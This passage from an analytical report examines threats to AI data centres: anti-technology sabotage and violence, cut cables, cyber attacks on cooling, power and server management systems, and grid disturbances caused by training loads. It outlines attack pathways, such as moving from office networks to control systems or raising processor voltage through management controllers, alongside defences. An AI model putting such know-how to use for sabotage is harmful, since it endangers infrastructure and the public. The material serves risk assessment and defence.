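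The threat to xAI's supercomputer in Memphis did not get nearly as far. The Independent reported that in February 2025 a man told a friend he wanted to burn down one of Elon Musk's data centres, and the friend called the police. Officers arrested the 25-year-old on 20 February and charged him with an act of terrorism. The Associated Press's *Man who said he was upset with Musk and Trump charged* cites an affidavit saying he had already decided not to go through with it. Neither report mentions a conviction or sentence.

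In November 2025 an anarchist cell burned part of the construction site for an AI campus at Equinix's data centre in Meudon, near Paris (Lubrano, 2026). In a statement, the cell accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide because of its alleged links to companies that develop AI for weapons and border control. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, describes the attack in *War Against Technology* but gives no estimate of the damage or of any delay to the project.

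### Shootings at American substations

On 16 April 2013, attackers fired at an electrical substation near San Jose, California. Pool Re reports that the gunfire disabled 17 transformers carrying power to Silicon Valley. The utility rerouted electricity and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took almost a month. *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism* (Humpal, 2026), a review of 50 years of extremist attacks on American infrastructure, describes the case as still unsolved. Without a suspect or a credible claim of responsibility, nobody can say whether nearby technology companies were part of the motive.

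Humpal describes the shooting as a template for later attackers. In December 2022, gunfire at substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers. Police had caught nobody by March 2026, though many people assume right-wing extremists were responsible.

Two months after the Moore County attack, American authorities broke up a neo-Nazi plot against five substations around Baltimore, Maryland. One of the plotters said they wanted to "completely destroy this whole city". The plot followed a strategy called accelerationism, which uses violence to hasten the collapse of society. Prosecutors alleged at trial that the attacks could have caused about $70 million in damage, according to Pool Re. In August 2025 a judge sentenced one of the plotters, Brandon Russell, to 20 years in prison. The published accounts do not mention data centres as a target, but a blackout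 on that scale would have forced any data centres in the area to run on their generators.

### The Berlin blackout

Early on 3 January 2026, arsonists burned power cables near the Lichterfelde power station in south-west Berlin. The attack cut electricity to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses, according to grid operator figures in Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* (2026). Some 10,000 households had power again within a day, but most of the others waited in freezing weather until 7 January, when engineers completed a temporary repair. The Polish research institute OSW (2026) calls the outage the city's longest since 1945. Hospitals stayed open on emergency generators, but the German broadcaster DW (2026) also reported disrupted rail lines and widespread internet outages.

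An anarchist network called the Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group), active since 2011, claimed the attack. Lubrano attributes at least 13 attacks on infrastructure to the group, including one in 2024 that stopped production at Tesla's German factory for several days.

AI was one of several reasons the group gave for the attack. It named "the fossil fuel economy" as a target along with "energy-guzzling" technologies such as AI, and objected to digital surveillance and smart cities. It also called on others to sabotage a range of targets, including data centres, the chip industry, yachts and golf courses. The group itself burned the electricity supply to a residential part of the city. None of these accounts reports that the fire put a data centre out of action, so the Berlin case shows that some people hostile to AI can cause a blackout, but not that they can stop AI systems.

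The authors apologised to poorer residents, who they said were not the intended targets. In a second statement they wrote that they would have chosen a warmer time of year if they had known the consequences. Other attacks on the grid have also missed their supposed targets. In 2022 anarchists in Grenoble aimed at two makers of electronic components but cut power to thousands of people and hundreds of other businesses, Lubrano reports. A September 2025 arson at Berlin's Adlershof technology park interrupted power to about 50,000 households and businesses and caused up to €70 million in damage, according to Mandurino (2026) in *Tatverdächtige identifiziert*.

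### Cut cables on land and at sea

A data centre that loses its fibre connections can continue a training run, at least until the run needs data from elsewhere, but users can't reach a chatbot or cloud service that runs there. Operators therefore lease several cables that follow different routes. This protects them less if two routes share a duct or a bridge, or if someone cuts both.

That happened to the German railways on 8 October 2022. Saboteurs cut two fibre-optic cables that were meant to back each other up, one near Herne in western Germany and the other in Berlin. This disabled the railway's radio network and stopped trains across northern Germany for about three hours. The distance between the cables would have protected the network from an accident such as careless digging, but not from people who cut both.

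Subsea cables are harder to repair, because a specialist ship has to find the break and lift the cable, which can take weeks. Most countries with many cables can send traffic another way, though with longer delays. An island or small country with only one or two cables may have no other route.

Ships' anchors and fishing gear regularly break cables by accident, so a break alone is weak evidence of sabotage. In December 2024 the tanker Eagle S dragged its anchor across power and telecoms cables between Finland and Estonia. Investigators identified the ship within hours, and Finnish prosecutors later charged the captain and two officers, who denied doing it deliberately. In October 2025 a Helsinki court ruled that Finland had no jurisdiction over damage outside its territorial waters and dismissed the case without resolving the question of intent.

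### Why attribution is hard

Sabotage on land can also be hard to attribute. In early September 2026 someone attacked substations in the German states of Brandenburg and North Rhine-Westphalia. ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026) reports that security officials in both states said they could not rule out a foreign power. The suspicion was reasonable, because Germany had just blamed Russia for an attempted drone attack on Leipzig/Halle Airport, and Western governments accuse Russian intelligence of organising arson and other sabotage across Europe. Within days, however, the interior minister said that a single climate activist was probably responsible. Police arrested a 48-year-old man on 8 September, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundesanwaltschaft übernimmt Ermittlungen zu Strom-Sabotage* (2026) reported on 10 September that federal prosecutors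 had taken over because the cases were so serious.

Letters claiming responsibility don't reliably identify attackers. After the Berlin fire, some people suspected a Russian operation disguised as anarchism. The group that claimed the attack denied this, according to Brussels Signal's *German group that claimed to be behind Berlin blackout denies Russian involvement* (2026), but an anonymous denial proves little. In a third letter, people who said they had founded the Volcano Group in 2011 disowned the attack. Computer Weekly points out that nobody can verify who wrote any of the letters. OSW reports that the authorities accepted the original claim as authentic, which links the attack to the group but doesn't identify the individuals.

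Identifying suspects took much longer than repairing the cables. Mandurino, citing the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*, reported in July 2026 that federal police had identified suspects in the January attack. Investigators had also named four suspects in the Adlershof case, who were challenging in court the seizure of their phones and other devices. If they win, prosecutors may be unable to use evidence from those devices.

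An operator can restore power without knowing who cut it, but a government needs to know who was responsible to choose its response. It would answer arson by local activists with arrests, and arson by a foreign intelligence service with sanctions or more severe measures.

### Violence around data centre disputes

In April 2026 attackers in the United States targeted people instead of equipment. At about 12:45 a.m. on 6 April someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son were at home. Neither was hurt. A note on the doorstep read "No Data Centers". Associated Press' *Indianapolis councilman says shots fired at home* (2026) reports that the week before, Gibson had supported rezoning land in his district for a data centre. Police called the shooting isolated and targeted, and the FBI assisted them.

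Four days later a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set a gate on fire. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), authorities allege that the 20-year-old suspect then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. They say he had written about AI's danger to humanity and had travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder.

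The two attacks arose from different grievances, one about a local building project and the other about the technology itself. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that two incidents do not prove that a unified movement exists. Lubrano likewise sees separate individuals and cells choosing similar targets, with only limited coordination.

Less prominent people have also received threats. A township treasurer in Michigan resigned in May 2026, citing death threats during a dispute over a data centre, according to The Soufan Center (2026), a non-profit that studies extremism. In California, deputies arrested a 22-year-old for allegedly threatening a developer in a Facebook group (MCAC, *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats*). The Soufan Center also reports that Extinction Rebellion activists attacked a Microsoft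 data centre in the Netherlands in July 2026 in protest at electricity use and the power of the very rich.

Nearly all opposition to data centres is lawful. People object at hearings, demonstrate, go to court and vote. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026) cites a count of 833 opposition groups in 49 states, which blocked or delayed 75 projects in the first three months of 2026. Sabotage has had far less effect on the construction of AI sites.

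Police forces do not always distinguish peaceful opponents of technology from extremists. *Wired* obtained more than 1,000 pages of reports by American security agencies on "anti-technology extremists", according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*. Critics quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* fear that the label could lead to surveillance of peaceful opponents. Lubrano also objects that treating ordinary critics as suspects would seem to confirm the extremists' claim that technology serves state control.

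### Why most attacks achieved little

Police stopped Pendley and the man who threatened xAI because each talked about his plans. Pool Re notes that complicated attacks give police more chances to intervene because they need supplies and often accomplices. Police have the fewest such chances against a person who needs little equipment and tells nobody. The German suspect of September 2026 allegedly attacked or tried to attack sites in three states, and the search for him lasted days.

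If an attack cuts the power, batteries and generators can keep a data centre running, but only while the fuel lasts. During the Berlin blackout, a site with two days of diesel would have needed deliveries when many others in the city also wanted fuel. At an AI site without backup power for its GPUs, even a brief outage would interrupt a training run.

Rerouting power over other lines kept Silicon Valley supplied in 2013. This depends on having enough undamaged lines with spare capacity, and a gigawatt campus needs far more of that capacity than an ordinary customer. Rerouting would also fail if attackers hit several points at once, as was planned in Maryland. Replacing destroyed transformers would then be the slowest part of the recovery.

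Cloud customers can also defend themselves by switching to another site, but Bloomberg Government reports that companies have had few real opportunities to practise this. An untested backup may fail when a drone strike or arson attack makes it necessary.

### Is the threat rising?

Humpal's figures cover the longest period, with 194 attacks and foiled plots against American infrastructure and related businesses from 1970 to mid-2025. The annual averages below are calculated from Humpal's counts.

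| Period | Environmental and animal-rights | Far-right and accelerationist | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1970s** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| **1980s** | 17 | 3 | 20 | 2.0 |
| **1990s** | 60 | 3 | 63 | 6.3 |
| **2000s** | 45 | 1 | 46 | 4.6 |
| **2010s** | 10 | 14 | 24 | 2.4 |
| **2020 to mid-2025** | 7 | 31 | 38 | 6.9 |

The yearly rate has nearly tripled since the 2010s, but it is only slightly above that of the 1990s. Humpal concludes that such attacks come in waves. Part of the recent increase may also be an artefact, because court records and press releases now make foiled plots easier to find. The figures are evidence of a growing threat to the electricity grid, which far-right plotters have attacked or planned to attack most often, but they are much weaker evidence of a growing threat to data centres.

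Known attacks on data centres themselves are so few that chance could explain a sharp rise. If attacks happened at random at a steady average of two a year, about one year in seven would still have four or more, which would look like a doubling. The number of sites is also growing, so attacks could become more common while the risk to each site stayed the same.

Many of the warnings rest on indirect evidence rather than on actual attacks. Salute, a company that sells guards and security technology to data centres, told Bloomberg Government in April 2026 of "an incredible uptick" in inquiries. Salute profits from such concern, and the inquiries came just after Iran's strikes on Amazon, so they probably reflect fear of what happened in the Gulf as much as any danger from local saboteurs. The Soufan Center does not sell security, but its evidence is also indirect. The Soufan Center (2025) warned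 of a possible new strand of violent extremism, partly on the basis of online comments about data centres. Its analyst Clara Broekaert told Heatmap that threats of physical action had risen since early 2024, but that most of the comments only expressed a negative opinion. Very few people who write such threats go on to carry out an attack.

The counts may be too low. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, points out that most attacks on AI-related targets attract little attention. Lubrano adds that existing databases often file them under broader labels such as "anarchist", and that no comprehensive database of anti-technology violence exists. Researchers who recoded the old cases might find more attacks in recent years, but also more in earlier years, which would make the present look less unusual.

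The record indicates that since late 2025, a few people have been willing to use violence over AI and data centres, and some have acted on it. This justifies protecting officials and construction sites, and planning for power cuts that last days. The record does not support claims that small groups are likely to disable a large AI data centre, and no such group is known to have done so.

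## How a cyber attack can damage data centre equipment

An attacker can reach a data centre's pumps, switches and batteries remotely by sending false commands to the operational technology (OT) that controls them. In October 2026, attackers sent false commands to refrigeration controllers in French shops, and at least 15 fires followed. A large data centre has more layers of protection than a shop, and the harm depends on how many of those layers fail.

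### From an office computer to a pump

Few pumps or chillers connect directly to the internet, so an attacker usually starts with an ordinary computer, perhaps by stealing the password of an office worker or of a company that maintains the cooling. The attacker then looks for a machine that communicates with the OT, such as the one engineers use to monitor temperatures. Control of that machine may be enough, because many older control systems never check who sent a command. The attacker can then make the equipment malfunction, for example by stopping a pump. If nothing corrects this, the servers overheat or lose power, and some may be permanently damaged.

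Many data centre devices are only one connection away from a machine that an attacker might reach. Claroty's *Data Center Exposures and the Pathways Putting Data Center Assets at Risk* (2026) covers more than 174,000 pieces of data centre infrastructure, of which 18 per cent were at most one connection away from a system with risky links to the internet. The share was higher for cooling (32 per cent) and for the units that distribute power to the racks (41 per cent). Claroty sells protection against this problem, and an attacker one connection away from a device does not yet control it. Still, the figures are evidence that the separation between office networks and OT is often weak.

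Attackers can also get in through a supplier. *France Blood Service Hack Sends Blood Storage Temperatures to 110°C* (Poireault, 2026) reports that hackers reached the French blood service's cold rooms by attacking one of its suppliers, then changed the refrigeration settings at three plasma stores. According to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Target French Blood Storage Systems, Reportedly Setting Temperatures to 110°C* (2026), alarms alerted staff, who stepped in before the service lost any plasma.

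A safety device can stop a cyber attack from damaging equipment if it doesn't depend on the computer that the attacker controls. A circuit breaker opens when the current is too high, a spring-loaded valve releases excess pressure, and a separate thermostat can cut the power to a heater. An alarm is less reliable if it takes its readings from the compromised computer. Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

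Attackers can also target safety devices that are computers. In 2017, the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Mechanical and hard-wired devices offer stronger protection because an intruder can't reprogram them remotely.

### The attack on French refrigeration

The French shop attack is the closest real case to an attack on data centre cooling. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a French government report, describes how attackers took over cooling controllers at about 700 sites on the night of 11–12 October. The victims included branches of Carrefour and Leclerc, small butchers and an abattoir. The attackers changed the defrosting settings, which spoiled large amounts of food. There were 15 known fires, equivalent to about 2 per cent of the sites. The attackers also tampered with equipment at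 small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects.

France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the organisation that claimed the March drone strikes on Amazon. CERT-FR bases this attribution on the attackers' servers and tools, traces of Farsi and early publicity from an outlet linked to the unit. France summoned Iran's ambassador and will seek European sanctions, according to *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026). DomainTools Investigations' *Cold Trajectory* notes that nobody has independently corroborated the attribution, and that a group linked to Russian military intelligence had earlier claimed the attacks. It still finds that the French account fits the unit's record, because over three years operations linked to the unit progressed from defacing screens to disrupting equipment and then to causing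 physical damage.

Data centres are harder targets than the shops in at least two ways. DomainTools Investigations describes the refrigeration controllers as accessible from the internet, which is rare for data centre equipment. The attack also happened on a Sunday night, when few shops would have had staff on site, whereas large data centres have engineers on duty around the clock. The case is strong evidence that someone is willing to use cooling controls for sabotage, but weaker evidence that the same people could get into a well-run data centre.

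### How quickly an AI rack heats up

An NVIDIA B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). A rack full of these chips quickly warms even liquid coolant if the heat isn't removed.

Suppose a 100 kW rack has a loop that holds 200 kg of water, and the chillers stop while the pump keeps running. Warming one kilogram of water by 1°C takes 4,186 joules, so warming the whole loop by 20°C takes 200 × 4,186 × 20, or about 16.7 million joules. The rack produces 100,000 joules a second and would therefore take about 167 seconds. The time shrinks as the power rises:

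| Rack power | Time for 200 kg of water to warm by 20°C |
|---|---|
| **30 kW** | 9 minutes 18 seconds |
| **100 kW** | 2 minutes 47 seconds |
| **140 kW** (Microsoft's recent design) | 2 minutes |
| **600 kW** (NVIDIA's 2025 display model) | 28 seconds |
| **1 MW** | 17 seconds |

These times are approximate, because a more powerful rack would probably have more water, and the metal and surrounding air also absorb some heat. Some sites keep a large tank of chilled water to delay overheating, and this can add many minutes.

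If the pump stops, there is far less time to respond, because the water elsewhere in the loop no longer reaches the chips. If a metal plate on a 1,200-watt chip holds 100 grams of water, that water would warm by 20°C in about 7 seconds, ignoring the heat the metal absorbs. Engineers could hardly diagnose a fault that quickly, so protection has to be automatic.

Chips that tolerate warmer coolant give operators more time. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) cites a commercial cooler whose maker claims it works with water entering at 53°C. If the water in the 100 kW example started at 33°C, it would reach that limit after 167 seconds. If it started at 43°C, it would take half as long.

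Attackers may be able to overload the cooling without compromising operational technology. *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (2021) describes how a malicious customer in a shared data centre could run its machines so hard that the total heat exceeds the cooling capacity. It cites a study in which attacking 2 per cent of the servers changed thermal conditions across a whole data centre. Such an overload is possible because some operators install less cooling than all their customers could need at once. An operator with spare capacity, or one that can limit a customer's power, is much less exposed.

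### Why overheated chips usually survive

Processors contain temperature sensors and slow down as a first response to overheating. Most of a busy chip's power is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, so lowering both by 20 per cent reduces this power to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, of its original level. A chip producing 1,200 watts of heat would then produce about 610, and the coolant would take nearly twice as long to warm.

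If the temperature still rises, a protective circuit switches the chip off. On modern processors this shutdown doesn't depend on the operating system, so malware that controls the operating system can't simply cancel it. The chip stops producing heat as soon as it loses power, and the heat left in the metal and water is too little to melt anything. An attack on the cooling system is therefore much more likely to interrupt work than to destroy accelerators.

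Some damage is still possible, because chips age faster when they run near their temperature limit for long periods, and hard disks and batteries tolerate heat less well than processors do. In a liquid-cooled hall, leaks and condensation may be a greater danger than heat because they put water on live electronics. Leak detectors that automatically close a valve reduce this risk, even if an attacker controls the main cooling system.

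### What happened in the 2022 heatwave

On 19 July 2022 the temperature in eastern England passed 40°C for the first time on record, and cooling failed at several British data centres. These accidental failures are good evidence of what a successful attack on cooling would do. Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) describes a common-cause failure in one London building, where several cooling systems meant to back each other up failed at the same time.

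Google's engineers received an alert at 2.33 p.m. London time. They first shut down some of the cheap virtual machines that Google rents out with the right to interrupt them. At 6.05 p.m. they switched off the servers in the building to protect the hardware, which stopped about 35 per cent of the virtual machines in that availability zone. Repairing the cooling took about four hours, but restoring the services took another 14. A few machines were still not working 35 hours after the shutdown.

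The disruption also spread beyond the building. While responding, Google's staff accidentally routed internal traffic away from all three London zones instead of one, and took about six hours to correct this. An outdated rule for placing data also meant that more than one copy of some files depended on the same building. Google promised to audit its cooling worldwide and to find ways to shed heat gradually, so that it would not have to switch off a whole building.

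Oracle also had an outage that day. SiliconANGLE's *Google and Oracle suffer outages in UK from record-breaking heatwave* (2022) reports that both companies shut down some services to prevent damage.

Two London hospitals were disrupted for much longer. Their data centres were at separate sites so that either could take over from the other, but the heat disabled both. The trust's review, Guy's and St Thomas' (2023), lists 371 affected IT systems, including patient records and prescriptions. Staff worked on paper, and planned surgical admissions fell to 71 per cent of their usual July level. Recovery took several weeks and £1.4 million of unplanned spending, some of it on specialists to retrieve data from damaged disks. The review attributes the outage to poor cooling, ageing equipment, confused responsibilities and too little action on the day. By the time it was published, it had found one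 case of moderate harm to a patient.

Google turned its machines off in time and lost about a day. The hospitals had older equipment and few people who understood it, so the same heat caused lasting damage. This difference matters for judging an attack. Cooling failures still happen at the largest companies. Google Cloud (2026) reports that one on 15 July 2026 interrupted three services in a Dutch zone for nearly 15 hours.

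### Power equipment and batteries

An attacker who controls power equipment can turn off the servers, or wait for a grid failure and stop the backup from working. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) is an attractive target because nearly all the servers in an ordinary data centre depend on one. SecurityWeek's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Disrupt Data Centers* reports that Claroty's researchers found two flaws in network cards for UPSs made by Vertiv. Together, the flaws could have let an outsider run software on the card without a password. CISA, the American cyber security agency, gave them a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 in *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY*. The researchers also found serious flaws in a widely used cooling controller made by Trane. Both manufacturers have issued patches, which protect only the sites that install them.

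A sudden loss of power can corrupt data, but it rarely destroys a server. Restoring power incorrectly can be more dangerous for large rotating machines. In the 2007 Aurora test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used remote commands to reconnect a diesel generator to the grid while the two were out of step, and the mechanical stress wrecked the generator. Data centres have many diesel generators, but relays that block out-of-step connections can prevent this damage if an attacker can't change their settings.

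Batteries store enough energy to start a fire. If a lithium-ion cell gets too hot, its chemical reactions can produce heat faster than it escapes. This process, called thermal runaway, can start a fire that spreads from cell to cell. A battery management system, which is itself a small computer, disconnects the cells when their voltage or temperature leaves the safe range, and fuses provide a second layer of protection. In 2022 the security firm Armis reported that it had remotely made a UPS overheat until it smoked. It did this in a laboratory, on a smaller type of UPS than large data centres use, and the manufacturer released patches.

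An accidental fire at the South Korean government's main data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025 shows how much damage a battery fire can do. It started while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries away from the servers to make the site safer. The fire burned 384 battery packs and took about 22 hours to put out. Police blamed the way the workers had handled the batteries, and there is no evidence of a cyber attack.

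The government first counted 647 systems out of service and later raised the figure to 709. The fire destroyed 96 of them. Operators shut down most of the others because the fire had disabled the cooling and they feared the servers would overheat. Online postal banking, identity checks and many other public services stopped.

The worst permanent loss was 858 terabytes of civil servants' files on G-Drive, a government storage system that had no backup elsewhere because officials considered it too large to copy. Most systems were working again within weeks, but the last took about three months. A cyber attack that started a comparable fire would probably have similar effects, although the attacker would have to defeat both the battery management system and the fuses.

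### Destroying a processor through its management system

An attacker can reach the chips more directly through server management systems. On some server boards, the baseboard management controller (BMC) can send instructions to the component that supplies voltage to the processor. The processor's protection against overheating may not prevent damage from excessive voltage, which can destroy its circuits almost immediately.

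Chen and Oswald (2023), in *PMFault*, tested whether an attacker without physical access could damage the processor on a widely used Supermicro server board. They assumed the attacker already had full administrative control of the server's software, as ransomware gangs often do. They used weaknesses in the management system to raise the voltage far above the processor's rated maximum, which destroyed the processor within seconds. They repeated the test on an identical processor and then stopped, for "environmental and financial reasons". Lowering the voltage instead caused calculation errors that exposed secret keys.

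They also found that a server board from another maker, ASRock, was vulnerable to a milder attack that switched off the processor and kept it off until somebody visited the server. This would be a serious problem if it hit thousands of servers. If 10,000 servers each needed a five-minute visit, technicians would spend about 833 hours on the work.

The researchers tested two processors of one model, and nobody has published a similar demonstration on the accelerators in a modern AI rack. The underlying weakness was the lack of a fixed upper limit on the supply voltage. Supermicro's next generation of boards, designed before the company heard of the research, rejects unauthorised firmware and filters commands to the voltage supply. Chen and Oswald examined one of these boards and judged it not directly vulnerable. Supermicro said it was looking into fixes for older boards. The researchers recommended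 a hard-wired voltage limit as the lasting solution, because a future software flaw might let an attacker bypass any filter.

In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed another BMC flaw, this time in MegaRAC, BMC software from the company AMI that many server makers use. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10 and could let an attacker take control without a password. Eclypsium warned that the attacker could then corrupt the firmware so that the server no longer started, or possibly damage components with excessive voltage. AMI issued a fix that month, and server makers including HPE and Lenovo adapted it for their own machines. In June CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and it was the first BMC flaw on that list. CISA did not identify the victims, and no public account describes physical damage.

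In September 2025 another security firm, Binarly, disclosed two flaws in how Supermicro's BMCs check new firmware. One bypassed a fix that Supermicro had released in January. An attacker with administrative access could have installed malicious firmware that would remain even after the operating system was reinstalled. Supermicro released further updates, but operators must install them server by server and usually restart the BMC, so old versions can remain in use long after a fix exists. Keeping the management network separate from the internet and from ordinary users protects servers in the meantime.

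### Has a cyber attack destroyed data centre hardware?

No public report confirms that a cyber attack has physically destroyed hardware in a data centre. The damage Chen and Oswald described happened in a laboratory, and the fires in France were in shops and food businesses. Real attacks through BMCs have destroyed data instead. In 2021 the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz described malware that hid in the management chips of HPE servers and repeatedly wiped their disks, but the machines survived.

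Attackers have made large numbers of devices simpler than servers unusable. In October 2023 an attack corrupted the firmware of more than 600,000 home and small-office internet routers in the United States within three days. The routers had not burned out, but they no longer worked and the provider had to replace them. Corrupted firmware is probably a more realistic threat to servers than melted chips, although engineers can often repair a server by rewriting the chip that stores its firmware.

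Some attacks could have gone unrecognised or unreported. A failed pump looks much the same whether a fault or an intruder stopped it, and a company may not want to tell its customers about a break-in. Cyber attacks on cooling and power controls also leave less evidence of who was responsible than a physical strike does, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. But destroying a substantial part of a large data centre would cause a long outage and many orders for new equipment, which would be hard to hide. The public record is therefore better evidence that large attacks have not happened than that small ones have not.

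AI sites contain thousands of nearly identical servers with the same firmware, so a flaw in one is usually present in all of them. An attacker who found a way to destroy one server might be able to destroy the others the same way, whereas accidental hardware failures normally affect a few machines at a time. Installing updates in stages and limiting how many servers one administrator can change at once would reduce this risk.

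### How AI-assisted flaw-finding changes the odds

AI models can now find serious software flaws with little human help. In a contest that ended in August 2025, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, automated systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software at an average cost of about $152 per task. Models have improved considerably since then. This ability helps both manufacturers checking their own products and attackers looking for a way in. Whether it makes OT more or less secure depends largely on how quickly operators install fixes.

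The average number of known, unfixed flaws equals the rate of discovery multiplied by the time each takes to fix. If researchers find 12 flaws a year in a site's control systems and the operator takes six months to install each fix, an average of six known flaws are open. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, that number rises to 12 unless the operator halves the delay. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who may compare the old and new software to find the flaw.

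OT operators would struggle to install updates faster. They may have to stop a chiller to update its controller, and some equipment stays in service for decades after its software becomes obsolete. Claroty found outdated firmware in 40 per cent of the building management systems in its data. Of the sensors and other small connected devices, 23 per cent had flaws that attackers had already used elsewhere, so an attacker doesn't need AI to find new ones.

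The attackers in the French case also used simpler methods. CERT-FR reports that they scanned for exposed equipment with an existing tool and had possessed programs for controlling several brands of industrial device since at least 2024. A better ability to find software flaws would have helped them little, because the controllers were already accessible. It matters more at sites that have closed off the easy ways in, where an attacker needs an unknown flaw in remote-access software, a BMC or the barrier between the office network and OT.

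AI could also help with the physical part of an attack by explaining manuals and control programs to someone with no engineering experience. But the commands that cause real damage depend on the layout of the site, and attackers can rarely test them without being noticed. The French fires suggest that crude commands can sometimes be enough if the equipment lacks an independent safety device.

An example with invented numbers shows where AI is likely to matter most. Suppose an attacker has a 40 per cent chance of entering the office network, a 20 per cent chance of reaching OT from there, and then a 25 per cent chance of stopping the cooling. The chance of a shutdown is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 2 per cent. If independent safety devices fail one time in 20, the chance of lasting damage is 0.1 per cent. If AI doubles the attacker's chance of success at each of the three digital steps, the chance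 of a shutdown rises eightfold to 16 per cent. The chance of lasting damage also rises eightfold, but only to 0.8 per cent, because better software does not affect a fuse or a hard-wired voltage limit.

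## How computing loads can disturb the power grid

A data centre can disturb the grid that supplies it if its power use repeatedly rises and falls, or if it suddenly stops drawing power. Both have happened by accident. Three papers from 2026 describe how an attacker might cause such disturbances, but almost all their evidence comes from small laboratory systems and simulations.

### Why training draws power in a rhythm

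The accelerators in a training run compute in step and then wait for one another's results, so their power use rises and falls together. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a smoother rack power supply, gives the example of a training job on 50,000 GPUs that draws 35 MW during computation and 7 MW while the GPUs exchange results. The draw changes within milliseconds, much faster than a power station can adjust its output.

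The pattern can repeat for as long as training lasts. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) describes sustained swings of tens of megawatts, with each cycle lasting about one to 20 seconds. Pauses to save checkpoints also contribute to the swings.

Not all training causes such strong, regular swings in power use. In *Rented Oscillations*, Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured two training jobs on one GPU and found that the well-optimised job drew almost constant power, while the inefficient one alternated between high and low. Developers have a commercial reason to reduce these swings, because GPUs are expensive to leave idle. But keeping every chip busy is harder when thousands of them have to exchange results.

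The size of the power swings also depends on the mixture of jobs. Alexakis and colleagues modelled three data centres with the same average power use. When a single training job filled the site, the swing from peak to trough was 58 per cent of the average. With many jobs running at different rates, it was only 12 per cent because most of the rises and falls cancelled out. With three large jobs taking 40 per cent of the power, it was 29 per cent, even though nobody had coordinated them. Answering users' questions produces a steadier load because the questions arrive at random.

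### How resonance amplifies a swing

Mains electricity alternates 60 times a second in North America and 50 times a second in Europe. This rate, the grid frequency, depends on the balance between supply and demand. If demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators slow down slightly and the frequency falls. If demand suddenly drops, they speed up and it rises.

Generators in different places also swing against one another, like weights joined by springs. Each pattern of swinging has a natural frequency, the rate at which it repeats after a single disturbance. Damping makes the swings die away. Engineers describe its strength with the damping ratio, ζ (zeta), which is zero if the swings never die away and higher if they fade quickly.

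A rhythmic push at the natural frequency adds energy in every cycle. The swings grow until damping removes energy as fast as the push adds it. This effect is resonance, and a swing that an outside rhythm keeps going is a forced oscillation. For a simple system with one natural frequency, the final swing is larger than the effect of the same push applied steadily by a factor of

1 / √((1 − *r*²)² + (2ζ*r*)²)

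where *r* is the rate of the push divided by the natural frequency. When the two match, *r* equals 1 and the factor becomes 1/(2ζ).

| Damping ratio | Amplification at the natural frequency | Amplification 20 per cent below it |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 50 times | 2.8 times |
| **5%** | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| **10%** | 5 times | 2.5 times |
| **20%** | 2.5 times | 2.1 times |

Weak damping is therefore dangerous mainly when the rhythm closely matches the natural frequency. The swings also need time to build up. At 5 per cent damping they take about ten cycles to reach 95 per cent of full size, and a change in rhythm during that time would interrupt their growth.

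A real grid has many natural frequencies, and the same data centre can have a large effect in one place and a small one in another. Krajacic and colleagues show that two sites whose power demand fluctuates at the same frequency may reinforce or weaken each other's effects. If each site alone would disturb a point on the grid equally, the two together disturb it less than one would only if their effects arrive there more than a third of a cycle apart.

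The formula also assumes that doubling a swing in demand doubles the grid's response. This holds for small swings, but in simulations Krajacic and colleagues found that a large enough swing could cause oscillations that grew without limit, even in a grid that was stable against small disturbances.

### Simulated swings in American grids

In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) tested how AI training might affect simplified models of the western and north-eastern American grids. In the western model they placed seven data centres of 1 GW each, which together used 11.5 per cent of the electricity. Although only a fifth of each site's load fluctuated, the frequency at the worst-affected generator swung by about 0.2 Hz from peak to trough. In the north-eastern model the largest swing was about 0.1 Hz.

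Ko and Zhu then halved the inertia of the western generators (their resistance to changes in speed), and the swing grew to more than 0.4 Hz. But when they replaced seven generators with renewable sources, the swings became smaller than in the original model, even though total inertia was lower still. The replacement had removed a natural frequency of the grid that was close to the rhythm of the training. In these models, a match between the grid's natural frequency and the rhythm of the training mattered more than inertia.

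Spreading the data centres across the western grid made the oscillations worse, because the sites could then excite several patterns of oscillation at once. Clustering them instead made the local voltage fall so low in one run that the simulation stopped.

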